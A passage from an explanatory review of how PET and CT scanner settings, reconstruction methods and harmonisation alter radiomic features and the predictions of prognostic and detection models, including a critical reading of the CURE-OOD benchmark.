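Using both techniques raised SUVmax by 22% and SUVmean, the average uptake within the tumour outline, by 23%. It cut the measured tumour volume by 21%. Most of the change came from point-spread-function modelling. Total lesion glycolysis, which is SUVmean multiplied by volume, fell by only 5% because the rise in SUVmean largely offset the fall in volume. A model that uses total lesion glycolysis would be less affected than one that uses SUVmax or volume separately.

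Point-spread-function modelling raises SUVs much more in tumours than in the liver, according to *Does PET Reconstruction Method Affect Deauville Score in Lymphoma Patients?*, a study of 126 patients. *The association of tumor-to-background ratios and SUVmax deviations* reports that even among liver metastases, the change in SUVmax varied with the contrast between the tumour and its surroundings.

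Penalised reconstruction limits noise by scoring an image lower when neighbouring voxels differ greatly, so the software can run many more corrections without making the image too grainy. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty; the hospital in *Changes of [18F]FDG-PET/CT quantitative parameters in tumor lesions* uses 400. *Bayesian penalized likelihood PET reconstruction impact on quantitative metrics* (Young, Mugu and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with standard reconstruction in 104 scans from 52 lymphoma patients. SUVmax and SUVmean were higher with the penalised method.

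When the same radiologist read both versions, the Deauville score differed in 25% of cases. Doctors use this five-point score to judge how well lymphoma has responded to treatment, partly by comparing the tumour with the liver. Radiologists sometimes score the same image differently on a second reading, so reconstruction may not explain all of the 25%.

After reconstruction, many hospitals smooth the image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each voxel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The filter's width, in millimetres, determines how far the averaging reaches. Smoothing lowers noise but also lowers the peak values in small tumours. Large voxels have a related effect, because each one averages everything inside it.

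Together, the filter and voxel size can greatly change SUVs on the newest scanners. Holman, Willson and colleagues (2025), in *EARL compliance on the Biograph Vision Quadra PET-CT*, adjusted images from a long-axial scanner to meet EARL, a European standard for comparable scans. They needed filters 4 to 7 mm wide and, in most modes, larger voxels. Compared with the hospital's usual images, SUVmax fell by 26–54% and SUVmean by 23–46%. These figures come from only three lesions in each of two patients, but both values fell in every mode.

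The difference for an individual patient can also be much larger than the average. *Challenging the significance of SUV-based parameters in a large-scale retrospective study* compared clinical and EARL reconstructions in 166 patients with lung lesions. SUVmax was on average 0.67 higher on the clinical images, but the reported 95% range ran from 3.19 lower to 4.54 higher. Subtracting 0.67 from every clinical value would therefore leave a considerable error for many patients.

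### Why small tumours are affected most

A PET scanner cannot produce a perfectly sharp image, so some of a tumour's signal appears in the voxels around it. In a large tumour, the centre is far enough from the edge to keep its full value. In a small one, the blur reaches the centre and lowers even the highest reading. This is the partial-volume effect. Physicists measure it with spheres of known activity and calculate the recovery coefficient:

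recovery coefficient = measured activity ÷ true activity

A small lesion with a true SUV of 8 measures 4.0 if the recovery coefficient is 0.5 and 6.4 if it is 0.8. A sphere 10 mm across would have these values at its centre if the image blur were about 7.7 mm and 5.5 mm wide, respectively, assuming a Gaussian blur, uniform uptake in the sphere and none around it. The table shows how the blur affects two common ways of measuring the sphere's volume, which is actually 0.52 cm³.

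| | Blurrier image | Sharper image |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery coefficient at the centre | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| SUVmax | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Volume with SUV above 4.0 | 0 | 0.21 cm³ |
| Volume with SUV above 41% of SUVmax | 0.71 cm³ | 0.49 cm³ |

With a fixed threshold of 4.0, the lesion has no measurable volume in the blurrier image, because only its central point reaches the threshold. In the sharper image, its measured volume is less than half the true volume. With a threshold of 41% of SUVmax, the sharper image gives the smaller volume, because its higher maximum raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.62 and excludes the blurred rim.

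The fixed threshold works much better in large tumours. For a ball 4 cm across, the same calculation gives 30.8 cm³ in the blurrier image and 32.2 cm³ in the sharper one, a 4% difference. Measurements in patients fit this pattern. In *Combatting the effect of image reconstruction settings on lymphoma [18F]FDG PET*, Ferrández, Eertink and colleagues (2022) reconstructed scans from 19 lymphoma patients in three ways and outlined 56 lesions with nine methods.

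The table shows the median volume in each sharper version, divided by the volume in the blurriest version.

| Outlining method | Point-spread-function modelling, 4 mm voxels | High resolution, 2 mm voxels |
|---|---|---|
| SUV above 4.0 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| SUV above 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SUV above 41% of SUVmax | 0.73 | 0.65 |

A fixed threshold therefore makes the volume fairly stable for a typical lesion in this group. The ratios still varied around the median, and with the 4.0 threshold the middle half of the high-resolution ratios ran from 0.91 to 1.16. Many of these patients had large tumours, because the studies that supplied the scans recruited people with at least one tumour 3 cm or wider.

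Losing one small lesion hardly changes the total tumour volume of someone with 200 cm³ of lymphoma, but it can change other measurements, such as the distance from the bulkiest lesion to the one farthest from it, which the three-measurement lymphoma model uses. If the bulkiest lesion is in the abdomen and the only lesion in the neck falls below the threshold, that distance could shrink by tens of centimetres.

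Recovery can even vary within one scanner. Holman's team placed a phantom at five positions along the long-axial scanner. The average recovery of its largest sphere varied by 2–5%, but in one mode that of the smallest fell by up to 25% towards the ends of the scanner. Moving the bed continuously during the scan, in the scanner's most sensitive mode, reduced the largest variation to 11%. Two lymph nodes with the same size and uptake could therefore have different SUVs if one is near the middle of the scanner and the other is near the end.

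These differences carry over into a network's input. Ma and colleagues scaled their images so that an SUV of 25 becomes 1. With that scaling, the lesion's centre would enter the network as 0.16 from the blurrier image and 0.256 from the sharper one. They also resampled every scan to 2 mm voxels, which puts the images on the same grid but does not make them equally sharp. When software divides a 5 mm slice into thinner ones, it estimates the values in between and cannot restore detail lost to averaging in the original slice.

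### Texture and AI denoising

Texture features describe differences between neighbouring voxels, so noise and blur both change them. Azimi, Cheraghi and Zaidi (2026), in *Impact of dose reduction and multi‐parametric harmonization on multi‐organ radiomics robustness*, tested this in 550 patients scanned on two long-axial systems. They reconstructed each scan from progressively shorter parts of the recording, down to 1% of the full time, and calculated 107 radiomics features in 21 organs and other body regions. Only 35 features agreed well across all the versions in at least one region. Average uptake was the most stable, agreeing well in ten regions.

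These conditions were harsher than hospitals would normally use, and some simple features remained stable down to 5% of the scan time. But the team used the same organ outlines for every version, and in practice noise can also move the outline, which would add to the variation. The results cover several tracers and come from healthy organs rather than tumours.

Hospitals increasingly use AI to remove noise from PET images. Developers typically train a network on pairs of images, one made from part of a scan's data and one from all of it, so that it learns to estimate the cleaner image from the noisier one. The review *Innovations in clinical PET image reconstruction* describes a commercial network that was trained on 313 such pairs and uses five neighbouring slices to produce each cleaned slice.

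Doctors can find nearly the same lesions in denoised short scans as in full-length ones. In *Artificial intelligence-based PET denoising could allow a two-fold reduction*, a study of 195 patients, denoised scans of half the usual length agreed with full scans on 836 of 856 lesions, or 97.7%. Without denoising, agreement was 88.7%. Seven lesions appeared only in the full scans and 13 only in the denoised ones. *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition [18F]FDG PET* tested scans as short as 30 seconds per position and found slightly poorer detection, although lesion measurements were similar.

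An image can look right to a doctor and still have different texture. In *Deep learning image enhancement algorithms in PET/CT imaging*, Bonney, Kalisvaart and colleagues (2025) tested two AI programs from a scanner manufacturer by comparing 93 radiomics features in the tumours of 20 people with sarcoma. Both programs were designed to imitate the hospital's preferred penalised reconstruction with time-of-flight. The first program's images differed significantly from the original images in 32% of the features, and from the reconstruction it imitated in none. For the second program, the figures were 54% and 19%.

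The programs' output therefore came close to the target reconstruction, which is useful if a prognostic model was developed on scans that also used that reconstruction. If the model was developed on scans that used the older one, switching on the AI program would change many of the features the model depends on. The 0% also offers limited reassurance, because with 20 patients and a very strict significance threshold, the study could easily miss moderate differences.

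### The same scan through the same network

Changes in SUV or texture matter to a prognostic model only if they change its predictions. Very few studies have tested this by giving a deep network different reconstructions of the same scan. Ferrández and colleagues did so in a 2023 study of their projection network for lymphoma. They took 20 patients scanned in Amsterdam and reconstructed each scan three ways.

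| Reconstruction | Median predicted risk | Median change within a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Older EARL standard, like most of the training scans | 0.47 | – |
| Newer EARL standard, with point-spread-function modelling | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| High resolution, with 2 mm voxels | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Sharper images gave higher predicted risks. If a hospital classified everyone above 0.5 as high-risk, at most half the patients would qualify with the oldest settings, and at least half would with either of the other two. The changes in predicted risk were also large compared with the differences between patients, since the middle half of the predictions from the oldest settings ran from 0.38 to 0.61. Blurring the sharper images before feeding them to the network reduced the median change to between 0.02 and 0.03.

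The study reports that the predicted risk rose in all 20 patients, but it gives a p-value of 0.055 for the newer standard. A paired test on such a result would give a p-value far below 0.001, so either the reported rises or the reported p-value is probably wrong. The median changes still show that reconstruction affects this network.

The results are weaker evidence on whether reconstruction explains the network's lower AUC at other hospitals. The predictions rose fairly regularly, with larger increases at higher risks, so the ranking of patients would worsen mainly at a hospital that mixed reconstructions. At a hospital that used only one, the main error would be in the predicted risks themselves. The team could not measure the AUC or determine which of the three predictions was most accurate, because the scans were anonymous and could not be linked to outcomes.

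Flattening the image keeps only the brightest values, which may make this network unusually sensitive to scanner and reconstruction differences. Three-dimensional networks might be less sensitive, or they might respond to texture changes that flattening hides. Neither possibility has been tested comparably.

More is known about networks that outline tumours. In *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model*, Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026) trained one on HECKTOR scans and tested it on scans from 50 patients and on 36 artificially damaged versions of each scan. On undamaged scans, the median overlap with the expert outline was 0.77 for primary tumours and 0.70 for lymph nodes on the Dice scale, where 1 is perfect. Blur, ghosting and movement lowered the median by less than 0.05. Uneven brightness and a form of striped noise lowered it much more,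 and sometimes erased lymph nodes completely.

Two cancer doctors judged 73% of the lymph-node outlines usable on undamaged scans, but only 28% on a small set with the most harmful kinds of damage. For primary tumours, the share fell only from 80% to 78%. The two worst artefacts are typical of MRI and would be unusual in PET/CT, so the drop for lymph nodes probably overstates the harm from changing scanners. Blur is closer to the effect of a new reconstruction, and it did little harm to the outlines. But risk scores can become unreliable even when the outlines remain stable, as the 2025 HECKTOR entry showed when its performance fell almost to chance.

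## How do scanners and reconstruction change a CT image?

CT values are easier to compare between hospitals than SUVs, because technicians calibrate every scanner against water and air. A tumour's average density therefore changes little between scanners unless the patient has received contrast agent. Its texture and edges change much more, especially with slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. It is less clear how often these changes make predictions of survival less accurate. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested survival networks on scans with settings they had not been trained on. The C-index fell by 0.001 to 0.30, but differences between the patients may explain part of the loss.

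### Current, voltage and contrast agent

Tube current and exposure time together determine how many X-rays the scanner uses. Noise follows the same square-root rule as in PET, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. The tumour looks grainier, but its average value stays about the same.

Tube voltage determines the energy of the X-rays. Most soft tissue absorbs X-rays much as water does, so its values barely depend on voltage. Bone and iodine absorb low-energy X-rays especially well, so they look brighter at low voltage. Iodine is the active ingredient of the contrast agent that staff inject to make blood vessels and many tumours stand out. The brightening from contrast builds up and fades within minutes, so it depends on the delay between injection and scan and on the patient's circulation. If contrast raises a tumour from 40 to 80 Hounsfield units, its input value to the network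 rises from 0.60 to 0.70 under the scaling that Ma and colleagues used.

Researchers often test settings on a phantom, an object they scan in place of a patient, because it doesn't change between scans. *Robustness of radiomics within photon-counting detector CT* used a phantom to test a new type of scanner that counts individual X-ray photons. The table shows how well radiomics features agreed when one factor changed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

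| What changed | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Phantom taken out and put back | 0.95 |
| Tube voltage | 0.94 |
| Dose cut to 1 mGy | 0.82 |
| Dose cut to 0.5 mGy | 0.76 |
| High-pitch scanning (the table moves faster) | 0.42 |
| Slice thickness | 0.38 |

Changing the voltage did hardly more harm than repositioning the phantom. Photon-counting scanners can also produce images that imitate a scan at a single X-ray energy. In *Impact of Different Energy Levels of Virtual Monoenergetic Reconstructions on Radiomic Features*, Vahidi Noghani, Rotkopf and colleagues (2026) found that features were stable under identical conditions but not freely interchangeable between energies.

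In scans of patients, it is harder to tell which setting is responsible for a difference. In *Prediction of Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Association of Oropharyngeal Cancer (OPC) Using Radiomics*, Reiazi, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2021) compared scans of 1,294 people with throat cancer, all from one Toronto hospital. Of 1,874 features, 53% differed significantly between Toshiba and GE scanners. But all 371 patients who had received contrast agent were scanned on Toshiba machines, so the iodine in the agent probably explains some of the apparent difference between manufacturers.

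### Slice thickness and pixel spacing

Each CT slice averages everything within its thickness. If a small lung nodule of 40 Hounsfield units fills 2 mm of a 5 mm slice and the rest is lung at −850, the slice shows 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × (−850), or −494. A 1 mm slice through the middle of the nodule shows 40. Thick slices also have less noise, because more X-rays contribute to each voxel, so a tumour's edge and texture look smoother.

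Many radiomic features change with slice thickness. According to *Deep learning–based CT slice synthesis improves radiomic feature reproducibility and discriminative performance*, Berenguer and colleagues found that 106 of 177 features were sensitive to slice thickness in a phantom, and Larue and colleagues found that fewer than half were stable between 1.5 mm and 3 mm slices. *Finding Reproducible and Prognostic Radiomic Features* compared 2.5, 3.75 and 5 mm slices from the same scans of people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver, and agreement was worst between the thinnest and thickest slices.

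Pixel spacing depends on the field of view, the width of the area the image covers. Most CT images are 512 pixels wide, so a 25 cm field gives pixels 0.49 mm wide and a 52 cm field gives 1.02 mm. Pixel widths at different hospitals varied across this range in the best-known early phantom study, which Dennis Mackin and colleagues published in 2015. Their phantom had ten blocks of materials such as cork, wood and rubber particles. *Harmonizing the pixel size in retrospective computed tomography radiomics studies* reports that they scanned it 17 times on 16 scanners from four manufacturers, each with its usual chest protocol.

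*Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* reports that the variation between scanners depended on both the feature and the material. A feature that is stable in cork may therefore be unstable in a tumour. Each hospital used its own protocol, so the study measured the combined effect of hardware and settings.

Feature measurements agree much better between scans when the settings stay the same. *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging* compared repeat scans of the same patients, using identical reconstruction settings for both scans. With two exceptions, the features describing size, three-dimensional density and edge frequency had agreement above 0.85 at all six settings tested.

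### Filtered back projection, iterative and deep-learning reconstruction

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray passes through the body from many angles. The oldest common method of turning these measurements into an image, filtered back projection, spreads each measurement back along the path the X-rays took and adds up the results. Back projection alone would give a blurred image, so the software first applies a filter, called the kernel, to the measurements. A sharp kernel boosts fine detail, which helps doctors examine lung or bone, but it also boosts noise. A soft kernel reduces both detail and noise.

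Iterative reconstruction repeatedly corrects an estimate of the image, as PET software does. CT scanners use it mainly to reduce noise, and hospitals often choose how strongly to apply it, for example at 50%. Deep-learning reconstruction uses a network trained to produce images that resemble high-dose, low-noise ones.

*Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods in 94 people with lung nodules. Each person had a standard scan and, seconds later, another at about a sixth of the dose. The table gives the noise in Hounsfield units.

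| Reconstruction | Standard dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 25.9 | 41.8 |
| Iterative, 50% strength | 19.1 | 31.4 |
| Deep learning, high strength | 14.1 | 24.0 |

Low-dose scans reconstructed with deep learning were slightly less noisy than standard-dose scans reconstructed with filtered back projection, the oldest method. With filtered back projection, noise rose by a factor of 1.6 when the dose fell, although it should rise by a factor of 2.5 if noise is inversely proportional to the square root of dose. The team measured noise in the windpipe, where the values may also vary for reasons unrelated to dose.

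Images with similar noise levels can still differ in texture. On the low-dose scans, average agreement between high-strength deep-learning reconstruction and filtered back projection was above 0.98 for features of shape and overall brightness but 0.88 for texture. Texture agreement between the two doses was 0.91 with high-strength deep learning and 0.90 with the other methods. A hospital that already uses high-strength deep learning can therefore lower the dose with little effect on most features, but switching to it changes the texture of the images given to an existing model. These results come from one scanner model, and differences in the nodule outlines also affected them because each nodule was outlined separately on every image.

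In people with lung cancer, *Reproducibility of radiomic features in CT images of NSCLC patients* found that the strength of iterative reconstruction affected radiomic features, while scanner and tube voltage had no significant effect. This seems to conflict with the large difference between manufacturers in the Toronto data, but contrast agent also differed in those data.

### When a changed image changes the answer

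Images from different scanners can differ noticeably without making a model less accurate. In *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) used 13 scanners in eight Swiss centres to scan a paper phantom printed with iodine ink to imitate a real patient's liver. Image features clustered by manufacturer even with a shared protocol, but a classifier could still distinguish cysts, metastases, benign blood-vessel tumours and normal liver in images from a scanner not used in its training.

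That task was easy because every scan showed the same six regions of the phantom, and the differences between tissues were larger than those between scanners. Relapse risk probably depends on subtler differences, which a change of scanner could hide more easily. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) warns that in networks pre-trained on large CT collections, the scans with the most similar features may share a scanner or protocol instead of a disease.

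A small change in measurement can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran a lung-nodule detection network on scans reconstructed with both a soft and a sharp kernel. Across 155 nodules, the measured diameter changed by an average of 0.27 mm between kernels. This moved 5% of the nodules across the 6 mm or 8 mm threshold that helps determine follow-up. In a larger set, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold, but none above 10 mm did.

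The network's confidence that a nodule was present did not change significantly with the kernel. In simulations, extra noise had the opposite effect, lowering confidence but leaving diameter almost unchanged. The simulated kernel was a poor substitute for a real one because it changed diameters by about 1 mm, far more than the real kernels did, but changed fine image texture only about an eighth as much. Developers who test a model with simulated scanner changes could therefore overestimate its errors in diameter and underestimate errors caused by changes in texture.

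Some of the same experiments have been done on models that predict future disease. Zhuang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Acquisition and Reconstruction Parameters*, reconstructed the raw data of 169 screening scans in six ways, varying kernel and slice thickness, and ran the lung cancer risk network Sybil on each version. Because the versions come from the same scan of the same patient, any difference in Sybil's output is due to reconstruction. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* (2025) reports that Sybil's risk score can be sensitive to both kernel and slice thickness. Converting images from one kernel to another might reduce this sensitivity.

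Reiazi and colleagues tested how much the scanner manufacturer affects a model that predicts HPV status. A model trained on Toshiba scans had an AUC of 0.75 on other Toshiba scans and 0.70 on GE scans. For a model trained on GE scans, the AUC barely changed, from 0.74 on other GE scans to 0.73 on Toshiba scans. The Toshiba-trained model scored 0.79 on an equal mix of the two, higher than on either manufacturer's scans alone, so differences of 0.05 in this study may not be due to the scanner.

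### The CURE-OOD benchmark

Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether acquisition settings affect survival predictions. They used RADCURE, a public collection of CT scans for planning radiotherapy in head and neck cancer. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the collection, lists 3,346 patients, all treated at one Toronto institution and scanned between 2005 and 2017 on machines from three manufacturers. The team kept the 2,366 patients who had a complete scan and an outline of the primary tumour.

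For each of four settings, the team divided the scans into a larger group with familiar values and a smaller group with unfamiliar ones. They trained a network on 1,200 to 1,541 familiar scans, then tested it on 100 other familiar scans and 100 unfamiliar ones. They repeated this for four outcomes: death, local failure (the cancer returns at the original site), regional failure (it returns in nearby lymph nodes) and distant failure (it returns elsewhere in the body). This produced 16 models. Each used a transformer that received a CT cube around the tumour, resampled to a common voxel size, and predicted risk over eight time intervals.

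The table shows the C-index on familiar scans, followed by the C-index on unfamiliar ones.

| | Pixel spacing | Exposure time | Slice thickness | Tube current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 0.976–1.172 mm | 1,000 ms | 2 mm | 300 mA |
| Unfamiliar setting | 0.805–0.969 mm | 1,831–2,289 ms | 2.5 mm | 305–490 mA |
| Death (792 events) | 0.716 → 0.668 | 0.725 → 0.686 | 0.658 → 0.657 | 0.743 → 0.682 |
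| Local failure (300) | 0.723 → 0.597 | 0.643 → 0.597 | 0.744 → 0.694 | 0.741 → 0.605 |
| Regional failure (134) | 0.797 → 0.770 | 0.815 → 0.613 | 0.741 → 0.577 | 0.690 → 0.638 |
| Distant failure (293) | 0.710 → 0.678 | 0.891 → 0.593 | 0.721 → 0.675 | 0.765 → 0.653 |

The score fell in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.09. The smallest fall was 0.001 (death and slice thickness), and the largest was 0.30 (distant failure and exposure time).

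Test sets of 100 patients are too small to measure most of these drops in performance. Kazmierski, Welch and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer*, tested models on 750 patients from the same hospital. Even with that many patients, the best model's C-index of 0.80 had a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.84. With 100 patients, the interval would be nearly three times as wide.

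If events were as common in the test sets as in the whole group, each set contained about 33 deaths, 13 local failures, 12 distant failures and 6 regional failures. The standard error formula for an AUC then gives each fall a rough 95% margin of about 0.16 for death, 0.24 for local failure and 0.33 for regional failure. No fall for these three outcomes exceeds its margin. The fall of 0.30 for distant failure exceeds its margin of 0.22, but it is the largest of 16 falls, so it is probably an overestimate. Its starting score of 0.891 also looks unusually lucky, because the models for distant failure averaged 0.73 on the other three familiar test sets. A fall from 0.73 to 0.593 would be 0.14.

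The fall in all 16 scores is better evidence of a real loss than any single fall. If the comparisons were independent, all 16 would almost never fall by chance. But the four outcomes come from the same pool of patients, and a patient whose cancer returns is also more likely to die. If each of the four settings counted as only one independent test, all four would show a fall by chance one time in 16.

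### Settings or patients?

Even a real loss in performance may have a cause other than the images. Hospitals replace scanners and revise protocols over the years, so an unfamiliar setting may mean that a patient was treated in a different period, perhaps with different radiotherapy or chemotherapy. Outsiders can't easily check this from the public records, because the hospital shifted the dates by an undisclosed number of days to protect patients' privacy.

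The settings may also reflect patients' size, since larger people need more X-rays and often a wider field of view, which means wider pixels. Contrast agent is another possible cause. Schmitz, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing the Performance of Foundation Model Derived Embeddings with Traditional Approaches* that 61.5% of RADCURE patients received it. In the throat cancer data from the same hospital, all the scans recorded as using contrast came from Toshiba machines. If exposure time or slice thickness differed between manufacturers, grouping the scans by either setting would also partly group them by contrast.

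Other things being equal, the longer exposures in the unfamiliar group should reduce noise by 26% to 34%, so the largest average loss, 0.15, occurred on scans that should have been cleaner. A network trained on noisy images can do worse on cleaner ones, but a difference between manufacturers or patients is at least as plausible an explanation. For pixel spacing and tube current, the familiar and unfamiliar ranges almost touch. For example, 300 mA counts as familiar and 305 mA as unfamiliar, though their noise would differ by less than 1%.

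Training a second network on scans with the unfamiliar setting would help to separate these explanations. If it also scored poorly on test patients whose scans used that setting, those patients would probably just be harder to rank. The 752 scans with 2.5 mm slices are enough to try this for slice thickness, although the smaller training set would itself lower accuracy somewhat. If the raw data still exist, researchers could also reconstruct the same patients' scans at both slice thicknesses.

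### Detectors for unfamiliar scans

A model would be safer if software could warn doctors when a scan differs from the model's training data. Zhao and colleagues tested nine existing detectors, most of them designed for networks that sort images into classes. They measured each detector's AUROC (another name for the AUC), which here is the chance that it gives an unfamiliar scan a more suspicious score than a familiar one. Averaged over the four settings, the detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.55. Several were consistently worse than chance, so they tended to rate the familiar scans as more suspicious.

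The reversal follows from the meaning of the network's raw outputs, called logits. In a network that recognises animals, a clear photo of a cat produces one large logit for "cat", while an unfamiliar image produces smaller logits. A detector called Energy exponentiates the logits, adds them up and takes the logarithm of the sum. It treats a large result as a sign that the image is familiar.

A survival network outputs a logit for an event in each time interval. In the formula that Zhao and colleagues use, the logit for no event during the whole period is fixed at 0. Most patients have no event in the early intervals, so training makes those logits strongly negative. On unfamiliar scans, the logits tend to be closer to 0.

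In an invented example, a network with three intervals gives a familiar scan logits of −4, −3 and −2, plus the fixed 0. The exponentials of these four values add up to 1.20, and the logarithm of that sum is 0.18. An unfamiliar scan has logits of −2, −1.5 and −1, plus the fixed 0, which give a sum of 1.73 and a logarithm of 0.55. Under the energy method, the larger logarithm counts as more familiar, so the unfamiliar scan is ranked above the familiar one. The paper explains mathematically why training produces this pattern, but its derivation codes survival in two opposite ways, so the measured logits are stronger evidence than the derivation.

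In this example, the predicted chance of no event is 1 ÷ 1.20, or 83%, for the first scan and 1 ÷ 1.73, or 58%, for the second. The sum in the energy score is always the inverse of that chance, so energy computed from these logits only ranks patients by predicted risk and scores high-risk patients as familiar.

Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative called HazardDev. The hazard is the chance of an event in a given interval among patients who have not yet had one. For each interval, HazardDev subtracts the average hazard in the training data from the patient's predicted hazard, then adds up the differences. The averages are the same for everyone, so HazardDev also ranks patients by predicted risk, but it treats high risk as unfamiliar. It should therefore behave much like Energy with its order reversed, which would turn an AUROC of 0.41 into 0.59. The published results fit this closely.

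| Average AUROC | Energy | Energy reversed | HazardDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Local failure | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Regional failure | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Distant failure | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

HazardDev was the best detector on average for every outcome, but it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar scan from a sicker patient. It would flag an ordinary scan from someone with advanced cancer, and it would rate a scan as especially familiar if the network underestimated the risk. The paper's figure captions also contradict each other, with one describing higher hazards on unfamiliar scans and another describing higher hazards on familiar ones. The AUROCs above 0.50 fit the first description.

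Detecting unfamiliar scans also revealed little about whether predictions were less accurate. For death prediction across pixel spacings, HazardDev detected unfamiliar scans with an AUROC of 0.60, and the C-index fell by 0.05. For regional failure prediction across slice thicknesses, the AUROC was only 0.52, but the C-index fell by 0.16. Across the 16 comparisons, detectability and loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.26 (95% interval about −0.27 to 0.67) and a rank correlation of 0.05. Noise in the C-index falls would weaken any real relationship, so a useful link could exist, but this benchmark does not demonstrate one.

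A hospital can often read the four settings in CURE-OOD from the values stored with the scan. Those records are less dependable for reconstruction. Soliman found that scans reconstructed by different methods could carry the same kernel label, "STANDARD". Four simple measurements of the image's noise and sharpness identified the reconstruction with an AUC of about 0.95 on patient scans. This figure is not directly comparable with HazardDev's, because soft and sharp kernels differ more than many of the settings in CURE-OOD. But HazardDev's main weakness is that it depends on the patient's predicted risk, and these measurements do not.

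## Can scanner differences be removed or made harmless?

Hospitals and researchers can greatly reduce scanner differences, but this has rarely made outcome predictions more accurate at a new hospital. This process, called harmonisation, can be done before the scan, on the finished image, or on features calculated from the image. Developers can also train a model to tolerate the differences that remain. Amirian and colleagues aim for a single decision rule to work on data from every source after harmonisation. Studies often check only whether measurements from different scanners have similar averages and spreads, which is much easier to achieve.

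### Common protocols and the EARL phantom test

The most direct remedy is to scan everyone in the same way, using a common protocol that fixes the dose per kilogram, the waiting time, the scan time and the reconstruction. *A review of harmonization strategies for quantitative PET* describes an American protocol that covers every step from acquisition to analysis and aims for a within-patient variation in SUVmax of 10–12%. At that level, two scans of an unchanged tumour could still differ by about 30%.

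In Europe, EARL, a company owned by the European Association of Nuclear Medicine, has accredited PET/CT scanners since 2010. *Implications of the Harmonization of [18F]FDG-PET/CT Imaging for Response Assessment of Treatment* describes EARL's test, which uses two phantoms. Staff first put 70 million becquerels of FDG in a six-litre cylinder. The tracer is spread evenly, so the SUV should be 1, and EARL accepts an error of up to 10%. This checks that the scanner agrees with the device that measures doses before injection.

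The other phantom contains six glass spheres, 10 to 37 mm across, that imitate tumours. Staff fill them with a tracer solution ten times as concentrated as the one around them. Software then calculates each sphere's recovery coefficient, which must fall within the limits for its size.

The first version of the standard, EARL1, suited the scanners of around 2010. Later scanners produced sharper images, and some hospitals had to blur them to pass. The second version, EARL2, therefore has higher limits. According to *EARL compliance measurements on the biograph vision Quadra PET/CT system*, the brightest voxel in the 37 mm sphere must measure 0.95 to 1.16 times the true activity under EARL1 and 1.05 to 1.29 times under EARL2. Noise and edge effects from point-spread-function modelling can raise this value above the true activity. Under either standard, two accredited scanners could differ by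 more than 20% in the SUVmax of the same large sphere.

A model developed on EARL1 scans may give different predictions on EARL2 scans. Kaalep, Burggraaff and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative implications of the updated EARL 2019 PET–CT performance standards*, reconstructed scans of 30 people with lung cancer or lymphoma to both standards. Across 55 lesions, the median SUVmax was 33% higher with EARL2. The median tumour volume, outlined at 41% of SUVmax, was 27% smaller.

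According to *EANM/EARL harmonization strategies in PET quantification*, accredited hospitals tend to keep two versions of each scan, a sharper one for doctors to read and a harmonised one for software to measure. The new EARL2 standard could have added a third, because a hospital in a long-running trial might need an EARL1 version as well as an EARL2 version and its own preferred one. Kaalep and colleagues avoided this by blurring the EARL2 images with a 7 mm filter, which brought the median SUVmax within 1% of the EARL1 value and the median volume within 2%. Individual tumours matched less closely, with volumes typically 6% too large in small lesions and 8% too small in large ones.

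Accreditation does little for existing scans, and most prognostic models depend on archived ones. Orlhac, Eertink and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Guide to ComBat Harmonization of Imaging Biomarkers in Multicenter Studies* that hospitals often don't keep the raw data needed to reconstruct the images again.

### Changing the finished image

Since resampling doesn't make scans equally sharp, researchers can also blur the sharper ones until they match the least sharp. If both blurs are Gaussian, the extra filter follows from a simple rule:

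filter width² = target blur² − existing blur²

The small lesion described in the PET section had a true SUV of 8. It measured 6.4 in an image with 5.5 mm of blur and 4.0 in one with 7.7 mm. Applying a filter about 5.4 mm wide, the square root of 7.7² − 5.5², to the sharper image lowers its reading to 4.0. The two scanners then agree, but both readings are half the true value.

Smoothing can also make a deep network's predictions more stable, as it did for the lymphoma network of Ferrández and colleagues, but nobody could test whether it made those predictions more accurate.

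Reconstruction kernel normalisation applies a similar idea to CT. Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Prognosis*, explain that software splits a scan into bands, from fine detail to coarse, and compares the strength of each band with the same band in a reference scan. If the finest band has a standard deviation of 30 Hounsfield units and the reference has 15, the software halves the values in that band. It repeats the process until the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.95 and 1.05 in every band. The correction does not distinguish noise from anatomy, so it would also weaken real structure in a lung with a lot of fine scarring.

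Neural networks can make more complicated conversions. A developer can reconstruct the same raw data with a sharp and a soft kernel, then train a network to turn one version into the other. *RA-CMF* (2026) notes that this conversion can make radiomic features more reproducible.

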